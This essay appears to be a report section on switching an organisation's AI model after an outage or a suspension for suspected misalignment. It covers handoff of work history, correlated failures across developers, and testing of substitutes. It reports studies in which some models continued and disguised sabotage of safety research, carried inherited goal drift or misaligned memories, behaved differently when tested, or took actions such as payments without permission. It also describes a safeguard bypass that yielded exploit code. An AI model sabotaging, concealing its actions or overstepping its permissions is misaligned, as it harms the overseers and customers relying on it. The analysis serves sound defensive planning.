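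There is little direct evidence of how large such a rush would be. Claude suffered a major outage in March 2026 during a surge in its popularity. But Improve the News' *Claude AI Suffers Major Outage Amid Popularity Surge* (2026) collects competing accounts, one of which attributes the outage to a fire at an Amazon data centre in the Middle East instead. OpenAI's trouble on 3 September is equally ambiguous. In June, rivals did not have to absorb Fable 5's users because those users could return to Opus 4.8.

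A suspension for suspected misalignment could strain other providers much more. If a large developer withdrew a whole family of models because it had trained them all in the same way, its customers would need replacements for months. Other providers could rent more computers or move some from training to serving customers, but capacity would be short in the first weeks. They might also raise prices or give priority to large contracts. Small customers, and public bodies that cannot approve new spending quickly, would then wait longest and be the first to press for the suspect model's return.

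An organisation can pay a second provider to reserve capacity for it. Reserving enough for its full load may cost nearly as much as using the second model all the time, because the provider has to keep the machines free, but few organisations need that much. The insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, of which 80 are urgent. If it already sends a tenth of its claims to the second provider, it has capacity there for 100 a day, and the provider is less likely to refuse claims within that regular volume. When the first model stops, the gateway can give those 100 places to urgent claims first. The insurer then doesn't need to rely on the provider for extra capacity, and can plan for its adjusters and fixed rules to handle part of the rest.

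## Whether work in progress survives a change of model

Even if the second provider has room for the insurer's urgent claims, its model has to take over some of them partway through. If a claim takes three days on average from arrival to decision, and 1,000 arrive each day, about 3,000 are open at any moment. When the first model stops, another model has to continue these claims or start them again. The handoff is the point at which it takes over.

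### What the replacement inherits

A model handling an insurance claim for a kitchen damaged by a leak might be suspended after it has questioned the customer, read a plumber's report, saved an estimate in the claim file and started booking a surveyor. The file is the easiest part to pass on because it is in the insurer's own storage. The conversation reaches the replacement only if the insurer's software has kept a copy and sends it. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes they write for use in later sessions.

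Half-finished actions are harder to pass on. The surveyor may or may not have been booked, and an approved payment may not have left the bank. The insurer should get the list of these actions from its booking and payment systems, because the conversation records only what the model reported doing.

The replacement also inherits assumptions. The first model may have decided early that the leak was gradual, which the policy excludes, and asked only questions that fitted this view. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Model, Old Habits* that current Claude, GPT and Gemini models do not expose their raw reasoning through their standard interfaces. The replacement can therefore see what the first model did, but often not why.

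### Whether the conversation arrives

Pandey and Singh built ContinuityBench (July 2026) to test whether a conversation survives failover. In each of its 150 conversations, the user states a fact, such as a preference for Thai food, then chats about other things and finally asks a question that depends on the fact. The first provider fails on that last question, and the gateway sends the question to another company's model. Over five runs, or 750 failovers, the second model recalled the fact 744 times (99.2%) when the gateway forwarded the whole conversation, and never when it forwarded only the last message.

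The design guaranteed the zero, since no model can recall a fact it has not received. Pandey and Singh, whose employer makes a gateway that forwards the history, say that discarding it is standard practice in the industry. But they also say that LiteLLM and Portkey resend the same request to the next provider, and in the usual format for chat applications that request already contains the whole conversation. An organisation with this set-up would lose nothing. One that leaves conversations on the provider's servers and sends only each new message does risk losing the history, so it should keep its own copy.

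The 99.2% comes from an easy task. The conversations had at most eleven messages, and the second model had to find one fact in them. It would have more trouble with a claim that involves forty documents.

Planners can learn more from two faults that appeared while Pandey and Singh were building the test. In one, a shared store mixed the histories of different conversations together. The system worked with five conversations at once, but with 100, only about 28% kept their context. At the insurer, the same fault could show one customer's medical details to another.

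The other fault was a retry storm, the kind of lockout that jitter is meant to prevent. A hundred conversations failed over at once to a provider that accepted 15 requests a minute, and each rejected request was retried exactly two seconds later, producing about 3,000 requests a minute. The limit never had time to reset, and the gateway eventually crashed. Longer waits with jitter stopped the storm, but the provider still accepted only 15 requests a minute, so the last of 100 customers would wait almost seven minutes.

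### How another model's history changes the answers

A replacement model that receives the full conversation may still do worse, or better, than if it had handled the conversation from the start. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), from NatWest bank and University College London, measured this difference in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*. They tested every possible pairing of nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers. One model handled every turn of a conversation except the last, which the other model handled. The researchers then compared the second model's score with its score on the same conversation when it had handled every turn, so that differences in difficulty between conversations would not distort the result.

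The study used 200 conversations from each of two benchmarks. In CoQA, a model answers ten questions about a passage. In Multi-IF, a user adds instructions about wording and format over three turns, and the model succeeds only if it satisfies all of them.

On Multi-IF, the handoff changed the success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points, depending on the pair of models. The change was statistically significant at the 95% level in 18 of the 72 pairs of different models (25%). On CoQA, scores moved by up to about four points either way, and the change was significant in 16 pairs (22%). About four pairs on each benchmark would show a significant change by chance alone.

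The largest loss came when Claude Haiku 4.5 took over from the small model GPT-5-nano, and the largest gain came when GPT-5-nano took over from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of that gain may have come from Sonnet handling the earlier instructions better, since those also counted towards the score.

The CoQA losses are more worrying than their size suggests, because the passage was still in the conversation and the second model could have checked every earlier answer against it. Khraishi and colleagues conclude that models sometimes stay consistent with inherited answers instead of rechecking the source. In the kitchen claim, the replacement model might keep treating the leak as gradual even though the plumber's report describes a burst pipe.

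The detailed results are somewhat reassuring for an organisation with a strong backup model. When GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 took over from another model, none of the 32 changes in score was significant at the 95% level. But Sonnet scored slightly lower on Multi-IF after taking over from each of the other eight models, and 200 conversations are too few to show whether differences of two or three points are real.

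Results on one task also don't reliably predict results on another. Khraishi and colleagues estimated how sensitive each model was to other models' histories, and the estimates from the two benchmarks had a correlation of only about 0.2. A backup that continues customer conversations smoothly may still do badly when it takes over a fraud investigation.

### Habits that travel with the history

Choi and colleagues studied longer work, in which agents shopped, planned trips or searched the web over several sessions, each depending on the earlier ones. They changed the model after about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the sessions. The replacements tended to adopt the earlier model's way of working. Qwen3.5-27B normally mentions its budget and checks its work more often than the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, but after inheriting the smaller model's shopping history, it did both almost as rarely.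 The smaller model usually searched for products with a few words, but with the larger model's history it wrote more detailed searches. In one example, it then bought an item that it had previously got wrong.

Inherited mistakes do not fully explain the changes in performance. When Choi and colleagues looked only at runs in which the two histories had the same pattern of successes and failures, stronger models' histories still generally helped weaker replacements, and weaker models' histories still hurt stronger ones, though by less.

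They then tried removing the earlier model's reasoning from the history, or replacing each session with a summary. The scores below are the average percentage of remaining tasks that the replacement completed:

| Change of model | Full history | Reasoning removed | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker to stronger: Qwen3.5-4B to Qwen3.5-27B | 23.7 | 25.3 | 29.9 |
| Weaker to stronger: Qwen3.5-4B to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.6 | 38.2 | 43.8 |
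| Stronger to weaker: Qwen3.5-27B to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.6 | 12.5 | 14.7 |
| Stronger to weaker: DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Qwen3.5-4B | 28.2 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

Summarising the history helps a stronger replacement and hurts a weaker one because the history contains worked examples as well as a record of the task. A summary keeps much of the record but removes most of the examples. A stronger model is better off without a weaker model's examples, while a weaker model loses good ones and may also lose intermediate results and checks that appeared only in the reasoning. Choi and colleagues could not tell how much each loss mattered. Even with summaries, the stronger models did worse than when they had handled every session themselves.

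The DASH method summarises only the weaker model's sessions, and only when the stronger model takes over. In its developers' tests with repeated changes of model, it beat passing on the full history in all 16 combinations of models, tasks and starting order.

Coding agents show a similar reversal. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) ran agents 58,000 times on real software problems, mostly with a change of model partway through. When a stronger model took over from a weaker one, it solved more problems with only the edited files than with the full history. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 72.4% rather than 69.2% after Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 79.7% rather than 67.5% after Luna. The history helped when the weaker model took over, raising Haiku's rate from 60.9% to 65.6% after Opus and Luna's from 75.4% to 81.0% after Sol.

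A replacement that receives only the files also has to rediscover information that the first model had already gathered. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of interrupted coding tasks, passing on the full history cut the successor's steps by 57–59%, and passing on notes cut them by 20–46%. The effect on how many tasks the successor solved was smaller and less consistent.

An organisation normally uses the best model it can afford, so its emergency replacement will often be weaker. After an ordinary outage, the organisation should therefore give the replacement the full history.

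### When the first model is under suspicion

This advice is harder to follow when a model is suspended for suspected misalignment. The history that lets a replacement continue the work may also lead it to continue the suspect behaviour, even if the replacement does not have the same flaw. But leaving the history out also does harm, most of all when the replacement is weaker, because it then loses the stronger model's guidance.

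The studies above measured ordinary habits, such as the length of a search query, in models that nobody suspected, so they do not show that a misaligned aim passes from one model to another. In a closer test, *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) gave agents a simulated investment fund and told them to maximise profit, while messages from stakeholders urged them to favour companies with low emissions. GPT-4o-mini, an older model, gradually shifted towards those companies. None of the newer models did so to any real extent when they started from the beginning.

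The newer models did worse when they took over one of GPT-4o-mini's runs after 30 steps. Over the next ten steps, Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. Versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and GPT-5-mini did so only when the instructions explicitly covered shares the fund already held.

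In a harder version, agents had to pursue low emissions for 32 steps before switching to profit. GPT-4o-mini carried on for ten steps after the switch, then another model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered in full within ten more steps. Most of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited. A replacement at the insurer could similarly decide new claims properly but leave the suspect model's wrongful refusals in place.

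Inherited drift was weaker when Menon and colleagues had agents order patients in a simulated emergency room. The agents were instructed to put insured patients first but pressured to put the sickest first. In the basic takeover test, only Qwen3-235B remained noticeably off course. The researchers suggest that the simpler task left less room for confusion, but the models' existing preferences about whom to treat first may also have played a part. The evidence is thin in both settings. The basic fund test used a single GPT-4o-mini run as its history, with ten repeats for each replacement model, and the emergency-room tests had only five repeats. The fund test also didn't examine a model pursuing a hidden aim, since GPT-4o-mini had only yielded to pressure.

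The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined deliberate harm more directly. It had four Claude models work as research agents inside an AI company and found that none sabotaged safety research unprompted. It then placed them in work where earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Mythos Preview also often tried to disguise what it was doing.

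These rates are low, but they show that some models will continue harmful work that they would not start. All four models come from one developer, so the rates may not apply to another developer's model. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that models can sometimes tell that they did not write the earlier turns. This can distort such tests, although in a real handoff another model did write those turns.

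Memory can carry harmful goals as well as useful notes. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) prompted a model to be misaligned and found that a different model that inherited its memory sometimes acted on the harmful goals stored there. Clearing the conversation but keeping the memory can therefore leave harmful goals in place.

### Choosing what to pass on

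The safest course is to restart every open claim from documents that the suspect model could not alter, such as the customer's original form and the plumber's report. If the 3,000 open claims are half finished on average, restarting them repeats 1,500 claims' worth of work. A replacement that can process 1,500 claims a day while 1,000 new ones arrive would need three extra days to catch up.

Restarting can even be cheaper. Ganz and colleagues calculated that abandoning Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 per task, including the wasted work. Continuing with the full history cost $1.61 and solved fewer problems. With the GPT-5.6 models, restarting solved more problems but cost $0.51, against $0.36 for continuing. A weaker replacement would lose quality by restarting. Luna solved 63.6% of its problems alone, compared with 81.0% with Sol's files and history.

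The choice can also decide whether a suspension is worthwhile. In the earlier arithmetic, switching was worthwhile when the fallback's risk was 2.5% but not when it was 3.5%. If passing on the suspect model's history raised the risk by that much, switching would no longer be worthwhile. Restarting the claims would avoid the extra risk, and the suspension would still be worthwhile if the restart cost less than £50,000.

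The insurer could also give the replacement a summary. When Ganz and colleagues moved work to a stronger model, summaries by the outgoing model gave the lowest cost, but after a suspension that model is either unavailable or untrustworthy. The replacement could write the summary itself, but it would first have to read the suspect history. A third model or a simple program could instead fill in a fixed form with dates, sums, documents received and actions taken, and link each entry to its source. The form should leave out the suspect model's conclusions, such as its view that the leak was gradual.

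Fixed forms also survive a change of model better than free notes. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open-weight models read each other's memories. When the facts were in a fixed format, accuracy hardly changed. With free notes, it fell by 13.28 percentage points in one direction and rose by 9.91 in the other, compared with when each model read its own notes. A likely reason is that one model kept much more of the important evidence (85.6% in a preliminary check, against 64.5% for the other). However, a fixed form cannot hold a detail that has no field.

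The insurer should keep the complete original history even if the replacement never receives it. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes so that the new model would perform at least 90% as well with them as with its own notes. They failed in all 48 cases without the original history, but succeeded in 34 of 48 in one direction when they had it. Investigators will also need the original history to work out what the suspect model did.

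### Replaying past cases before a failover

An organisation can test most of this before it has to switch. Khraishi and colleagues propose a "handoff regression", which replays past conversations through a candidate replacement. The insurer could take several hundred closed claims for which its adjusters have established the correct outcome, cut each one off at a random point, and have the substitute continue from there. The substitute would be connected to copies of the payment and booking systems that record its actions without carrying them out.

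The replacement model should also handle the same claims from the beginning. The difference between its scores when it takes over partway and when it does the whole claim is the effect of the handoff. Comparing its results with the first model's would mix that effect with the difference in the models' abilities. The insurer can then repeat the test, handing over the full history, a fixed form or only the files, and record which works best for each pair of models.

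The number of claims replayed limits what the test can detect. If the handoff changes the outcome of one claim in five, 200 replays measure its average effect to within about six percentage points, and 1,000 to within about three. The test can also miss rare harm. If 300 replays produce no harmful action, the insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, which could still mean up to 30 of its 3,000 open claims.

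The test should score the substitute on its decisions, not on its promises to follow the rules. Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, gave three open-weight models the same role, memories and rules, then pressed them to break the rules in 12 regulated fields. All three said they would follow the rules, but under pressure their decisions differed significantly between some pairs of models and not others. The insurer's replays should therefore include customers who insist on an exception and managers who want a step skipped.

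Replays become less reliable the longer they run, because the customer's later messages in the record are replies to the first model. Once the substitute asks a different question, a person or another model has to play the customer. Ordinary past claims were also handled by a model that was presumably behaving well, so replaying them doesn't test how the substitute would take over from a misbehaving model.

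To test that, the insurer has to plant faults in some of the histories, such as a valid claim that the first model has begun to refuse, or a payment about to go to an unconfirmed account. It should record whether the substitute continues the fault, stops, or goes back and corrects it. If the substitute continues faults when given the full history but corrects them when given only the fixed form, the insurer should send only the fixed form after a suspension for misalignment.

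## Whether rival models share the flaw that caused the suspension

Keeping a suspect model's history away from its replacement doesn't help if the replacement already has the same flaw. Rival developers train their models separately, so an organisation might expect the models to fail independently. Several large studies have tested this for wrong answers, but there is much less research on the kind of behaviour that might lead a developer to withdraw a model.

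### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose two models each get a fraction *e* of cases wrong. How often they both get the same case wrong depends on their error correlation, *φ* (phi). This is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they fail on exactly the same cases. Both models are wrong on a fraction

*e*² + *φe*(1 − *e*)

of cases. The formula follows from the definition of *φ*. If an error counts as 1 and a correct answer as 0, one model's errors have a variance of *e*(1 − *e*), and *φ* is the covariance of the two models' errors divided by that variance. Dividing the whole expression by *e* gives the substitute's error rate on the cases that defeated the first model, which is *e* + *φ*(1 − *e*). With an error rate of 5% for each model, the results are:

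| Error correlation *φ* | Cases both models get wrong | Substitute's error rate on the first model's failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 24% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 53% |
| 0.8 | 4.1% | 81% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% |

Either model would make 50 wrong decisions on the insurer's 1,000 claims a day, whatever the correlation. At *φ* = 0.5, the two models would both be wrong on about 26 claims. This overlap matters a great deal if the insurer suspended its model over one kind of case, such as valid flood claims that the model refused, because the substitute has to get those cases right.

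Correlation also matters if the insurer has the substitute review the suspended model's past decisions. When the only choice is to pay or refuse, the substitute can expose a mistake only by disagreeing with it. If the two models' errors were independent, the substitute would disagree with 47 or 48 of the 50 wrong decisions. At *φ* = 0.5, it would disagree with about 24 and approve the rest.

### Programs written separately

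Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method is only as reliable as promised if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in 1984 and published the results in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each version ran on a million test cases.

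Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the tests. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. Each shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers.

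In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents instead of students. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Two or more of these failed together on 429 of a million tests, whereas about 115 would be expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

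Combining programs still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while groups of three that decided by majority vote failed 131 times, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. An insurer that moves its claims from one model to another doesn't get this benefit, because only one model decides each claim. It would have to run several substitutes on the same claim, which might be worth the cost for its largest payments.

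*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Campos, 2026) reports a similar result for twelve models and 224 programming problems. Different models wrote more varied code than one model did on repeated attempts, but their programs still failed the same tests far more often than independent programs would. Even programs that failed in different patterns often had the same underlying fault.

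### Wrong answers in common

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. It used 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions on Stanford University's HELM leaderboard. The researchers also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions.

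When two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the Hugging Face questions, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On HELM, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Unlike *φ*, this measure leaves out how often both models are wrong. It shows how easily one model can appear to confirm another's mistake.

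Choosing a model from another company made only a small difference. On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company. Accuracy had a larger effect. By Kim and colleagues' regression, two models from different companies that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average would give the same wrong answer to about 74% of the questions they both missed, up from 60% for an average pair. An organisation looking for a substitute will naturally consider the most accurate models, and those tend to make the most similar mistakes.

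Models from different companies can also be very similar. One model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between the two.

Such agreement can mean that an applicant's second application gets the same result as the first. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews. If the employers had picked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have got none. Some of the 20% were presumably poor candidates whom any sensible employer would reject, so the difference doesn't measure error alone.

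Many of the models in that study are now old. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested models current in June 2026 and measured the *φ* used in the formula. Over a mixed set of questions, 15 models had an average correlation of 0.46 with models from other developers and 0.53 with models from the same developer. At those averages, if each model has a 5% error rate, a substitute from another developer would fail on 49% of the questions the first model got wrong, compared with 55% for one from the same developer. On a harder set, the average correlations were 0.38 and 0.40. The experiments used only 100 to 200 questions from each benchmark, so such small differences are uncertain.

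Averages over pairs can also hide the questions that every model gets wrong. All 15 models were wrong on 16 of the 480 mixed questions. In another test, 67 models from 21 developers all failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, about two and a half times as many as Chen predicted from the correlations between pairs. Because 17 is a small count, the true share could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. But if every model would get an insurance claim wrong, adding a third or fourth provider will not help, and someone at the insurer has to decide the claim.

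Models also make similar forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model gave a probability of "yes", and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82. Leaving out the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training hardly changed the average correlation.

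Those figures overstate how much the models have in common. Every model's error is measured against the same outcomes, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. A better sign of a common bias is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

### Choosing models that fail differently

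If brand names are a poor guide, an organisation needs some other way to find a substitute that fails differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which models would fail together from their answers to unrelated questions. They collected 50 answers from each of 38 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then compared the answers with a file-compression program. If *C* is the compressed size of a text, the distance between texts *x* and *y* is

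[*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*)).

If the texts compress to 100 kilobytes each and 120 together, the distance is 0.2, because most of the second text repeats patterns from the first. If they compress to 190 together, it is 0.9. Tieman and Markou also compressed scrambled versions of the answers to remove the part of the distance that came only from using different characters.

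The same models then answered questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For all 703 pairs, the researchers calculated how often both models gave the same wrong answer, corrected for chance and for wrong answers that attract most models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.167 among the pairs with the most similar answers and 0.086 among the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of two models' answers barely predicted shared failure.

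An organisation could run this comparison without access to the models' internals, but it would be only a rough guide. After Tieman and Markou adjusted for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the correlation between their diversity measure and shared failure was −0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to −0.12. They did not test whether choosing a dissimilar substitute reduces failures, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than expected by chance.

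### Where the similarity comes from

Spiro proposes three causes: developers build their models on the same basic architecture, train them on much of the same public internet text, and adjust them using people's ratings of their answers. The forecasting study could not separate these causes.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) explains mathematically why separately trained models can share a flaw if they learn from the same data. Suppose that one person in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn about only from examples. A random sample of 3,000 people will include nobody from that group about 5% of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). Two developers who use the same sample will therefore both miss the group about 5% of the time, compared with 0.25% if each draws its own sample.

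If the training data lacks the relevant examples, retraining on the same data with different random settings gives the model nothing more to learn from. Retraining helps only if the data contains the answer and the model missed it by chance during training. The proofs concern programs that sort cases into two classes, and language models learn from far more data. But a similar gap could affect insurance claims with rare combinations of circumstances, such as flood damage to a houseboat that the owner also rents out.

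A substitute can acquire the flaw more directly through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the substitute's developer trained it on the suspended model's answers, it may have learned the flaw along with the skills. Customers usually cannot find out from public information whether this happened, so the insurer should ask the provider before signing a contract.

Some biases that models share may come from people. Across five categories of question, Spiro found that the models' biases closely resembled those of human forecasters before ChatGPT appeared. Five categories is a very small sample, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if models do learn biases from human writing, the insurer's adjusters may share some of them, and replacing the model with people would not remove those.

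### Difficult questions and shared flaws

Models can have highly correlated errors without sharing any flaw. Suppose 90% of claims are easy, and both models always get them right. The other 10% are hard, and each model gets half of them wrong, independently of the other. Each model then has an overall error rate of 5%, and both fail on 2.5% of claims. The formula gives *φ* = 0.47, close to the average Chen found between developers, although the models share nothing except finding the same claims difficult.

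*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises this objection to earlier research, including the study by Kim and colleagues, with which it shares an author. To say that models agree too much, a researcher has to decide how much independent models would agree. A simple baseline uses only their accuracy. If two independent models are right with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, they should both be right or both be wrong on a share *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) of the questions.

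Jo and colleagues reanalysed both leaderboards with a baseline that also allowed some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess correlation then shrank considerably, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

The correction can also hide a real similarity, because researchers estimate a question's difficulty from the models' own results. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look difficult. Jo and colleagues found little excess correlation when they analysed OpenAI's models alone, but those models began to look unusually similar as they added other developers' models. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement.

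Jo and colleagues could not tell whether the similarity among the HELM models was real. The Hugging Face models formed two clusters that seemed to reflect who had made them and how, and that did not match differences in what the models were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that difficulty does not fully explain the similarity among these models. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a smaller analysis, also found that similarity remained after correcting for models' average performance on each task. Within a group of frontier models, the correction reduced the average correlation over 62 tasks from 0.90 to 0.84.

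How much this dispute matters to an organisation depends on why it is changing models. If it wants fewer wrong decisions on difficult claims, the reason for the correlation doesn't matter. As Knight and Leveson wrote of programs that fail on the same input, "it merely matters that they do". But if the insurer suspects its model of moving money without permission, correlated answers to exam questions are almost no evidence of whether a rival would do the same, so someone has to test the rival for that behaviour directly.

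### The exploit behind the June order

After the June order, Anthropic tested whether other models would do what had worried the government. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities in software and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code. It names eight models, including five of its own, two from OpenAI and Kimi.

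Anthropic had a strong interest in this result, because it wanted the government to lift the controls and the result suggested that Fable 5 posed no special danger. Anthropic reports that US government researchers tested its safeguards and thought them extremely strong, but this doesn't confirm its claims about rival models. Showing that a model could write the code once also doesn't establish how readily it would do so.

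A rival model's ability to write the same code also doesn't necessarily mean that it shares Fable 5's flaw, which was that someone had found a way around its safeguards. The rival may have had no comparable safeguard to get around. Whether GPT-5.5 shared the flaw or lacked the safeguard, a customer worried about this exploit would have gained little or nothing by switching to it.

Anthropic and several other companies are drafting a scale for judging how serious such bypasses are. One criterion is how far a bypass takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do. An ability that every rival already has would therefore score low. This makes sense for misuse, because an attacker who loses access to one model can turn to another.

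The same reasoning fails for misalignment. If the insurer's model might pay claims without permission, it is just as dangerous when the other seven models might do the same. The shared flaw gives the insurer less reason to switch to a rival and more reason to restrict whichever model it uses or give the work to people.

### Misaligned behaviour at different rates

Some of the experiments on inherited behaviour also included models from several developers. In Menon and colleagues' simulated investment fund, a user who suspended GPT-4o-mini for drifting could have switched to any of the newer models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic or Alibaba, provided the new model started afresh. If the new model had to take over work in progress, the best replacements came from OpenAI, which had also made GPT-4o-mini.

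Models from one developer can also differ widely. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the four Claude models continued sabotage that was already under way in 0% to 7% of cases, depending on the model. A substitute from the same company may therefore be much safer than the suspended model, but the customer can't assume so without testing it.

These results show why an organisation needs to know how often each model misbehaves, as well as whether they share a flaw. Suppose that the suspended model takes a forbidden action in 7% of risky situations and a rival does so in 0.5%. Both have the flaw, but switching prevents 13 of every 14 incidents. If the rival's rate is 6%, switching prevents only one in seven. A report that every developer's model misbehaved at least once would fit both cases, so the organisation couldn't use it to compare *p* with *q*.

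Telling two models' rates apart takes more tests when the rates are close. A researcher needs roughly 130 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 7% and 0.5% at the usual significance level, and about 460 to detect the difference between 7% and 3%. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, so a low rate is less informative than a high one.

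The rates also depend on the situation. A model may misbehave far more often in a test that leaves it no permitted way to reach its goal than it would at the insurer, where it can usually refer a claim to an adjuster. Such a test can show that a behaviour is possible in several developers' models, but the insurer cannot use the test's percentages to predict how many incidents to expect in a month.

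The insurer can't know whether the rival model has the flaw until someone tests it. The earlier formula can help estimate the chance if *e* now stands for the probability that a model has the flaw at all. Suppose the insurer put this at 10% for each model before the incident. Once it knows that the first model has the flaw, the chance for the second rises to 19% if *φ* is 0.1, and to 55% if *φ* is 0.5. Nobody has observed enough suspensions to know which value is closer to the truth, so testing the substitute is more useful than debating *φ* further.

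### Faults in the test itself

Models from every developer may fail a faulty test in the same way and so appear to share a flaw. A scoring error of this kind affected Chen's first results. The scoring program looked for the first letter of each answer, and it misjudged models that wrote at length. Its accuracy figure for Llama-4-Maverick was wrong by 26 percentage points, and the average error across the 15 models was 5 points. Chen then rescored all the answers with a better program.

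Some of the 17 mathematics problems that 67 models got wrong may have a mistake in the official answer. Someone has to read the problems to find out, because testing more models would not settle it. Question format also matters. When Chen's models had to write their own answers to a set of science questions instead of choosing from a list, the share of questions that every model got wrong rose to 12.7%.

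If a model marks the answers, its own errors affect the test results. Kim and colleagues found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. A judge that shares the flaw under investigation might therefore pass every model that has it.

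Tests of behaviour can go wrong in similar ways. Suppose the insurer tells its agent to settle every urgent claim the same day, and also to get a manager's approval for payments above £5,000. In the test, no manager replies. If models from four developers all pay without approval, they may share a tendency to act without permission, or the insurer may have given them conflicting instructions. The insurer can check by stating which instruction takes priority, and by giving the original task to a few adjusters. If the adjusters also pay without approval, the instructions are probably at fault.

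If the insurer's own instructions or tools caused the behaviour, they will probably cause it in the substitute as well. Similarly, an ambiguous specification led Ron and colleagues' agents, which used models from different developers, to write programs with the same errors. It is therefore better to find such a fault before paying to switch, and correcting the instructions would also have been cheaper than any of the fallbacks.

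### Testing a substitute for the flaw

To test a substitute for the same flaw, the insurer needs to know what the suspended model did, with which tools and under what instructions. It may not get this information. The government did not explain the security concern in its letter about Fable 5, so on the first night no customer could have tested another model for it. An insurer without this information should use the substitute only for drafts until it learns more.

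Once the insurer has a description of the flaw, it can write test cases that should provoke it. If the suspended model refused valid flood claims, the cases might include burst rivers, blocked drains and leaking roofs, with different sums and customers. The insurer also needs similar claims that the substitute should refuse, because otherwise a substitute that pays every claim would pass. As in the replays of past claims, the substitute should work only with copies of the real systems.

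Testing a substitute on the cases that led to the suspension makes almost any substitute look good. Suppose the suspended model refused 20% of valid flood claims, and investigators found ten of those refusals. A substitute with exactly the same flaw would refuse only about two of the ten if it ran each claim once, and there is an 11% chance that it would refuse none. The insurer should run each case many times on both models and compare how often they fail.

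Running the test on the suspended model also shows whether the test works. If that model passes, the test does not provoke the flaw and cannot show that the substitute is free of it. The insurer can do this safely only if it still has access to the model and can isolate it from live systems. If the developer has withdrawn the model, customers must rely on the developer or a government institute to run the comparison, and should ask for the number of runs as well as the result.

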